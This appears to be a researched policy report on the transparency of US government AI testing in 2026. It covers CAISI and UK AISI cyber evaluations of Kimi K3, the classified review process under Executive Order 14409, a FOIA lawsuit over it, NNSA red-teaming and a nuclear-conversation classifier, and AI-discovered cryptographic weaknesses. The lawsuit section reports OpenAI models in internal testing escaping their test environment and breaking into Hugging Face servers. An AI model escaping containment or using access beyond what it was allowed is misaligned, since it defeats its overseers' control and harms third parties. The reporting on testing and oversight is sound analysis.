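On July 23, six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI published again, this time with UK AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and four days before the company was due to make the model downloadable, so defenders had a little warning before attackers could run it on their own machines.

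The institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

The second test was the same 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that UK AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this.

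The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions of those models have safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it, so the gap may overstate how much more the American models would help an ordinary attacker.

In May CAISI named each American model and gave its scores. The July report referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and gave their average results. Four closed models had completed the network attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, but the report didn't name them. These models were already on the market, so their names can't have been secret. The institutes gave no reason for leaving them out.

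On the reporting checklist, the July report nevertheless does slightly better than the one from May.

| Item | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version | Met | Met |
| 2. Access | Partly met: safeguards not stated | Met |
| 3. Tasks and number | Partly met: task count for only one benchmark | Met |
| 4. Elicitation | Met | Partly met: token limit for one test only |
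| 5. Scores with uncertainty | Partly met: combined scores only | Met |
| 6. Baseline | Met: named American models | Partly met: American models unnamed |
| 7. Tester's own conclusion | Met | Met |
| 8. Who could edit or block | Not met | Not met |
| Total out of 8 | 5.5 | 6 |

After June, the last item matters more for CAISI than for most testers, because officials elsewhere in government have reportedly shown that they can block its reports. Neither report says who approved it.

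The Kimi K3 report also makes the June instruction harder to interpret. Without the instruction's text, outsiders can't tell whether officials made an exception for a joint project with Britain, whether the instruction never covered Chinese models, or whether the administration relaxed it.

### Questions from Congress and the November account

In their August 3 letter, the five senators asked the administration to explain which agencies evaluate models, what role CAISI plays, and whether independent experts can take part. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

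Ten days later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed the web page about the agreements. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study these and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

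Khanna was right about the gap, but it began before the June halt. CAISI measured censorship in its first two reports on Chinese models. It found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report, published more than a month before the halt, had no such results. CAISI didn't explain the omission.

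Criticism also came from outside Congress. In late August, Jake Taylor (2026) argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Washington should check powerful AI systems against "public and interpretable" safety benchmarks. Taylor runs an AI company, and Tech Policy Press, which published the piece, credits him with establishing CAISI.

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two unnamed former officials who said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure could lead CAISI to change or tone down its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions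 about the centre.

"Stopped publishing" is a little too broad, given the Kimi K3 report. It also went out of date about two weeks later, when CAISI published a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model, and SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The draft covers how to run uplift tests and doesn't report on any model. CAISI doesn't appear to have published results on a named model since July.

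### Why the public reports are about Chinese models

Since 2024, every CAISI report devoted to a particular model has been about a Chinese one. Secrecy is one possible reason, but the pattern began before the June halt.

The need for access to unreleased models explains part of the halt. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to publish, but an American developer that shares an unreleased model may insist on confidentiality. CAISI's current agreements aren't public, so it isn't clear whether they restrict publication. But access to unreleased models doesn't always require secrecy. CAISI's predecessor published results from its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and in 2026 UK AISI published detailed findings about named American models.

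CAISI's instructions explain more. The AI Action Plan required it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and NIST presented the first DeepSeek report as a response to that requirement. An agency with few staff will naturally write up what the president has asked for. Lutnick's comments suggest that the administration also liked the message that American models were ahead, and it had no similar reason to publicise an American model's dangerous abilities.

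CAISI's small budget is a weaker explanation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News, and preparing a careful public report takes time that staff could spend on the next test. This could easily explain why CAISI published so few of its evaluations. But writing a short summary of a finished test takes little work compared with running it, and a small budget doesn't explain why officials would order the centre to stop publishing.

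The changes of leadership don't explain the timing of the halt very well either. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. CAISI still published the DeepSeek V4 Pro report on May 1 and the Kimi K3 report in July. CAISI may have found it harder to resist the White House without a permanent director, though there is no direct evidence of that.

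The rate of publication has hardly changed so far. Between September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published three reports on models, or roughly one every three and a half months. At that rate, it would have published one or two in the six months after the halt, and it published one. Reports that the halt may have prevented are harder to count. CAISI had just renewed or signed agreements with five major American developers and was testing their models before release, so it had more to report than ever. The public doesn't know whether it had planned to publish any of those results.

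## The classified US test process under Executive Order 14409

Officials reportedly halted CAISI's reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The order created a separate system for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and it made the tests classified from the start. The administration has refused to release the system's rules, although the order does not make them secret.

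### How the process works

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build the system. The Secretary of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. All three secretaries had to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

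Their first job was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures advanced cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term with no public definition. Under the order's text, only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify.

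Their second job was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners, although people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. This part of the order also may not be used to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

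The NSA director makes the central decision, but the order's wording does not make it entirely clear what that decision is. One sentence directs the three departments to build the tests and "determine the threshold". The next assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The literal reading is that the director sets the threshold, but a broader reading is that the director also decides whether each model has reached it. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" about a particular model but does not specify who should answer.

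The order is even vaguer about who learns the results. It provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The three departments that run the process seem to decide what is appropriate, but the order sets no criteria or deadline and doesn't define a researcher. It doesn't mention sharing anything with the public or Congress. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer or researcher who didn't receive the results couldn't use the order to sue for them.

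### What secrecy protects

The government is keeping the public from seeing the tests and their threshold, the results for each model, and the rules of the process, and it needs a separate justification for each.

The case for hiding the test tasks is strong. A realistic cyber test may use real flaws in software in current use, as CAISI and UK AISI did when they tested Kimi K3 on flaws in Chrome. If some of those flaws are unpatched, publishing the test would show attackers how to exploit them. The NSA may also want to base tasks on methods it has seen foreign hackers use, and publishing those tasks would reveal what it knows. Even harmless tasks, if published, could end up in future models' training data.

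Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. Developers are best placed to game it, by keeping a model's score just below it, but officials may share the threshold with them even if it stays secret from the public. A foreign government that knew the threshold would learn what level of ability worries the NSA, but it would learn little from a number without the tasks behind it. The government could publish its threshold in general terms, as developers do with theirs, such as the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

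The risk of publishing results depends largely on timing. While a model is unreleased, a high score shows thieves that it is worth stealing, and a detailed breakdown could show them which kinds of system are exposed. Those risks shrink as defenders patch the flaws and other models catch up. There is some reason for caution even later, because outsiders could use a long list of scores for well-known models to estimate how hard the secret test is. But testers can publish scores without publishing tasks, as UK AISI did for Claude Mythos Preview when only selected partners had access to it. The US government could disclose even less, such as only that a named model had reached the threshold. It doesn't appear to have published any results from this process, so there is nothing to compare with the reporting checklist.

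The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules, which cover who reviews a model, what happens to it during the review, and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Exam boards publish the rules of an exam while keeping the questions secret. A few passages of the framework may need to be blacked out, because a description of how the government stores unreleased models could help a thief, and a list of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations to break into to reach a powerful model. Neither risk is a reason to withhold the criteria for choosing partners, or what happens if the government and a developer disagree when the 30 days are over.

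### The framework that nobody published

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the framework by its deadline, but it wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

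Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework, and on August 4 White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules were private.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents the same day, citing people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define either "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no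 single office runs it. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible.

If these accounts are right, the order's public text is a poor guide to how the process works. The order doesn't exclude open-weight models, but the framework reportedly does. This matters because nobody can recall an open model once it is out, so a review before release is the government's only chance to act on what it finds. One reasonable defence of the exclusion is that open models have lagged several months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so few would count as state of the art, and the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. But people can't debate the choice properly when they know about it only from anonymous sources.

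### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed freedom-of-information requests on August 7 with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had restricted Anthropic's models in June. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government had set up under another part of the order to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

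Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group's requests sought only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not classified information such as the tests' benchmarks and thresholds. Writing for the group about the case, Allen (2026) agreed in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models need rigorous testing but objected that the executive branch alone was deciding which companies could release their products.

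The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), no agency had by then produced any records, and the group asked the court to order disclosure by September 30. It argued for speed because the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on were due to expire that day unless Congress extended them, and because state legislators, investors and independent evaluators had decisions to make soon. It added that new models were already going through the review, with developers releasing more every few weeks or months. If the case took a year, several more models would go through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules.

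The lawyers also argued that the secrecy hindered safety research. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. Protect Democracy pointed out that evaluators working on this problem couldn't know whether the government's review tests for such escapes. Comparing the government's secrecy with OpenAI's disclosure is a little unfair, because OpenAI was explaining an attack that had already happened, while the government reviews models that outsiders don't yet have. But telling evaluators that the review covers escapes from test environments would hardly help an attacker.

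In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In their letter, the groups warned that secrecy could reduce public trust in the government, and argued that more public discussion would help the United States stay ahead of China in AI.

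The White House science office produced 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them from Protect Democracy and posted images of the first pages, which were mostly grey boxes. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed almost nothing except that the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

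Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On October 30 the government refused to release any of these records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite the September agreement.

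### The government's legal grounds

The government refused to release the records but supplied an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and the index, which cover 30 records and 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
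| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The numbers refer to exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 protects national security information, and the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including communications with the president, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' advice to their clients.

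The claim to Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified, but the official who spoke to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, only some passages may be classified, or the government may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index doesn't show which explanation is correct.

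Exemption 5 also seems a poor fit for the framework, which looks like a finished document and which the White House had already gone through with outside companies. The exemption makes sense for a draft order containing discussion between the cyber director's office and government lawyers. The government may have a better argument based on presidential communications, but it doesn't explain in its short description how that would apply.

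The case for withholding the messages about trusted partners is stronger. The government said it drew up the list of partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted for national security purposes. Companies ordinarily want to keep their customers' names from competitors, and attackers could target those customers. Neither concern applies to the criteria for choosing partners.

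Agencies must normally release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government said none of the 60 pages contained such a part. That would mean no usable passage of the framework was safe to publish, not even the exclusion of open models, which Axios had already reported. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6.

In the index, the messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already approving organisations before they had finished the rules. This fits what the public knew about that month. When the government began to lift its restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 in June, only selected trusted partners got the model back. Protect Democracy noted that OpenAI also limited its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request.

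The only record the government identified on the legal basis was the draft of the executive order, so the public has the order's general reference to the Constitution and the laws of the United States, but not the legal reasoning behind it. The index listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either no such document exists, the searches missed it, or the agencies didn't think it matched the request.

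### The administration's case and its critics

The administration presents the order as a way to improve security without burdening AI companies. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the goals as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. The best argument for the process is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that can find flaws in government or hospital software is most useful to defenders before attackers have anything similar, and a month of private access gives officials time to start fixing the flaws. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep it confidential. The NSA has people with the skills and security clearances for the work.

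The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that the agencies could carry out the test process. Its *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published two weeks after the order, pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that it wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million. The NSA had kept most of its resources but lost leaders in what the institute called a politically motivated purge. The Treasury understands threats to banks but, in the institute's view, lacks the expertise to lead work on AI risks across the government.

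The Brennan Center also asked who would make the final decision if government testers and developers disagreed about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it. Thirty days may be too short to finish the tests; an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Because the process is voluntary, a developer could apparently go ahead over the government's objections. But the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a June directive, so developers might doubt that the process is voluntary in practice. The Center also worried that companies and well-connected investors could lobby the president directly, and it wanted Congress to set testing standards and clear lines of accountability.

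The Brennan Center wrote this more than six weeks before the framework was complete, so the framework may well answer some of the Center's questions. It might include a procedure for settling disputes, for example. But while the administration keeps the text secret, it can't get credit for such a procedure, and critics can't judge whether it would work.

In October, the engineer Mingyan Liu made a more specific criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu argued that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it, so without an outside check, no independent expert can catch a mistake. Liu also objected that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

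The order's wording allows two readings of the NSA director's role, and Liu takes the broader one. But the concern also applies under the literal reading, because the director would still help build the test and set its threshold. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration, and consultation doesn't give any of them a veto.

UK AISI found that scores depend partly on how testers draw out a model's abilities, so mistakes in this kind of testing are easy to make. A model that scores just below the American threshold might cross it if the testers tried harder, and no outside challenge would prompt the agency to check again. A flawed test could also delay a fairly harmless model, and its developer might not learn enough about the result to contest it.

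One practical reason to give both jobs to one agency is that few people have the skills and clearances to do either. Adding another reviewer would also use up some of the 30 days. But the NSA doesn't have to check its own work, since the Federation proposes assessors at research centres that already work with the defence and security agencies.

### The September accord and its auditors

The administration's next step relied on companies checking themselves. On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, though some accounts list xAI instead of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).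 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published five commitments that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

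Neither the five commitments nor Executive Order 14409 requires a company or its auditor to publish the auditor's findings. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. Companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but Stan noted that the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The commitments remain voluntary, so a company could miss the hiring deadline without breaking a legal duty.

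The contract between each company and its auditor will therefore largely determine whether the public sees anything. A company could let its auditor publish a summary and disclose what the company had removed, as Anthropic did with METR in October. It could also limit the audit to checking whether staff followed internal procedures, but then even a fully public report might contain little evidence of what the models can do.

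## Results withheld because they could help an attacker: nuclear weapons and cryptography

Some findings should stay out of even the fullest public audit because publishing them would help someone do serious harm. Nuclear weapons and cryptography are the best examples. Nobody can recall a workable weapon design once it is public. Cryptography, the mathematics that secures messages, payments and software updates, can be replaced, but that takes years. Until then, anyone who knows how to break it can read or forge what it protects.

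A tester can withhold how an attack works (the method), what it achieves and against which target (the result), or the fact that there is a result. A bank that learns that a particular algorithm is weak can replace it without knowing the method. If the bank learns only that some algorithm is weak, it has to guess which systems to fix first, and if it learns nothing, it probably won't act.

Attackers read these announcements too, and if one names the weak algorithm, they learn where to look and that the search will succeed. This matters more now that AI can do much of the searching, so there is sometimes a good argument for withholding more than the method.

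### Why nuclear weapons information is secret by law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, and about producing the plutonium and enriched uranium they need, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produced it, whereas most other government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Read literally, the Act covers a design that a private citizen works out alone, and presumably one that an AI model assembles from public sources.

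American courts have never settled whether the government can enforce the Act that far. In 1979 the government won an order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

The argument for such a strict law is that publication would mainly help governments or groups that want a nuclear weapon but don't know how to build one. Countries with nuclear weapons already have that knowledge, and ordinary readers have little use for the engineering details.

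The law makes it difficult for an AI developer to test its own model. The government can't tell staff without security clearances which answers would help a weapons designer, because the explanation would reveal the secret. Those staff might therefore not recognise a dangerous answer.

### How the agency helped build a filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who can recognise such answers. In 2024 they began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, deliberately trying to draw harmful answers out of them. The work took place in a secure environment, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden had issued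 a memorandum in October 2024 calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

Anthropic and the NNSA then developed a program, called a classifier, that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation might be risky, which became the basis for the classifier. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations. The NNSA then checked the classifier's judgments of test prompts and helped refine it.

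Under this arrangement, Anthropic needed to know only which prompts were dangerous, so the NNSA could contribute its expertise without explaining the weapons science behind it. Someone who sent the filter thousands of slightly different questions might still learn roughly which ones it classifies as dangerous, but that would be much less useful than knowing the NNSA's reasons.

### What 96% accuracy means

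In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the filter had distinguished concerning nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* adds that the company was already using the filter on Claude's traffic, and that early data suggested it worked well on real conversations.

If the 96% comes from about 300 prompts, the filter got roughly 12 wrong, and the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 93% to 98%. But that range applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. People who want to evade a filter will use wording its designers didn't think of, so a high score on invented prompts is weak evidence about how the filter would handle their prompts.

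Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Missing a dangerous conversation could help someone build a weapon, while a false alarm might inconvenience a physics student. FedScoop noted that the filter could flag people who weren't trying to misuse Claude. False alarms could easily outnumber real cases, because so few people who ask about nuclear physics are trying to build a bomb. Suppose that 100 of every million nuclear conversations are dangerous, and that the filter catches 96 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 10,100 alerts, of which fewer than one in 100 would involve a dangerous conversation.

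A test of this size can't rule out that problem. Even if half of the 300 prompts were harmless and the filter flagged none of those, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. Data from real use could give a much better estimate of false alarms, because staff can review the conversations the filter flags. Counting the dangerous conversations the filter misses is much harder, since they produce no alert.

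The 96% figure also measures only the filter's performance. The NNSA's red-teaming addressed a different question, how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. A filter could reach 96% regardless of how much help the model behind it could give, so readers can't use the figure to judge how dangerous Claude would be without the filter.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. The Forum now has a programme on nuclear risks from AI, but it releases material only after experts have reviewed it. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that publications on the subject may create "information and attention hazards". An attention hazard is the risk of drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even without explaining it, so it can be a reason not to disclose that a result exists.

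### Attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic has been much more open about cryptography when it thought publication was safe. In July 2026 its researchers described two attacks they had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

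Outsiders could verify the HAWK attack fairly easily. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explained the next day why the AES attack was harder to check. Researchers can't demonstrate a small improvement to an attack by running it if the attack is still impractical. They can instead write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. But experts still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean matches the researchers' claim, because a computer will also verify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

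On November 30 Anthropic published a collection of results on lattice cryptography, with machine-checked proofs. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions, which are extremely hard to navigate without the right key. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, use lattices with a regular structure for efficiency. Anthropic had found that a quantum computer could exploit this structure to solve some of the underlying problems in fewer steps than previously known, but only for very large keys.

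Anthropic had shared the results on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The panel published its review on the same day as the results. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and c is a constant.

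If c is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. If the number of steps grew exponentially with n, the same doubling would raise it from 2^64 to 2^128. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against the new attack than cryptographers had expected.

The existing standards are still safe from the attack. They keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks, so this kind of growth doesn't apply to them directly. The attack also has an enormous fixed overhead. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks on those versions need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The panel expected researchers to improve the new attack soon, but it couldn't say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards.

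CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It also urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics. Anthropic said the attack had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). NIST remained confident in its standards.

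Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to Anthropic's model, so most of the reporting checklist hardly matters for judging whether the attack works. But the proof reveals much less about how capable the model is. Anthropic reported that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, which is reassuring only if the search was thorough. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what their models had attempted, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort went into each.

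### The weaknesses that nobody will name

On December 2 the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate press release, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

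The announcements came two days after the lattice papers, and many readers were unsure whether the two were connected. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in the papers, ones already in use. He said there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

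The NCSC's confirmation is useful because a second government with its own cryptographers called the discovery valid. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't explain how anyone had verified it, so outsiders can't tell whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the NSA's analysis.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

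The statement doesn't name the algorithms or the models, describe the attacks, or estimate the resources needed to carry them out. It also leaves unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with the official accounts, because cryptographers may call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack that takes much less computation than its designers intended, even if the attack still takes too much to be practical.

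The joint statement scores 1.5 out of 8 on the reporting checklist. It meets the item on the tester's own conclusion, because the companies speak for themselves. It partly meets the item on who could edit or block publication, because the companies disclose "close consultation" with the government on what to reveal and when, but not whether the government had a veto. It contains no information on the other six items.

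| Finding | Method | Result | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear filter, August 2025 | General approach public; weapons knowledge secret | 96% accuracy | What the figure implies, but not whether it is right |
| HAWK attack, July 2026 | Published | Published | Whether the attack recovers keys |
| Lattice attack, November 2026 | Published | Published | The proofs, what they mean and the estimated cost |
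| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | Withheld | Existence confirmed; algorithms and cost withheld | Whether the official accounts agree |

### Who withheld what

A nuclear weapon design is secret by law wherever it comes from. The law is less clear about mathematical discoveries that a private company makes for its own purposes, because Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The government can still classify its own analysis of such a discovery. No public document shows that the government formally classified the companies' findings or ordered the companies to stay silent.

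The companies presented much of the secrecy as their own decision. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The government consulted them on disclosure and left the algorithms out of its own announcements.

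The existence of the findings was secret for longer than the December statements suggest. VandeHei reported that the administration and the companies had been discussing them privately since the summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told both the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. CAISI therefore knew about an important capability that it hadn't mentioned in public. However, the companies' confidentiality and the risk to current systems are better reasons for its silence than the June order to stop publishing.

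The government's most far-reaching request was to restrict research itself. On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the Times relied on people familiar with the matter and that nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied the request. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

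VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. But according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" on such work since October, and Google had largely stopped in November.

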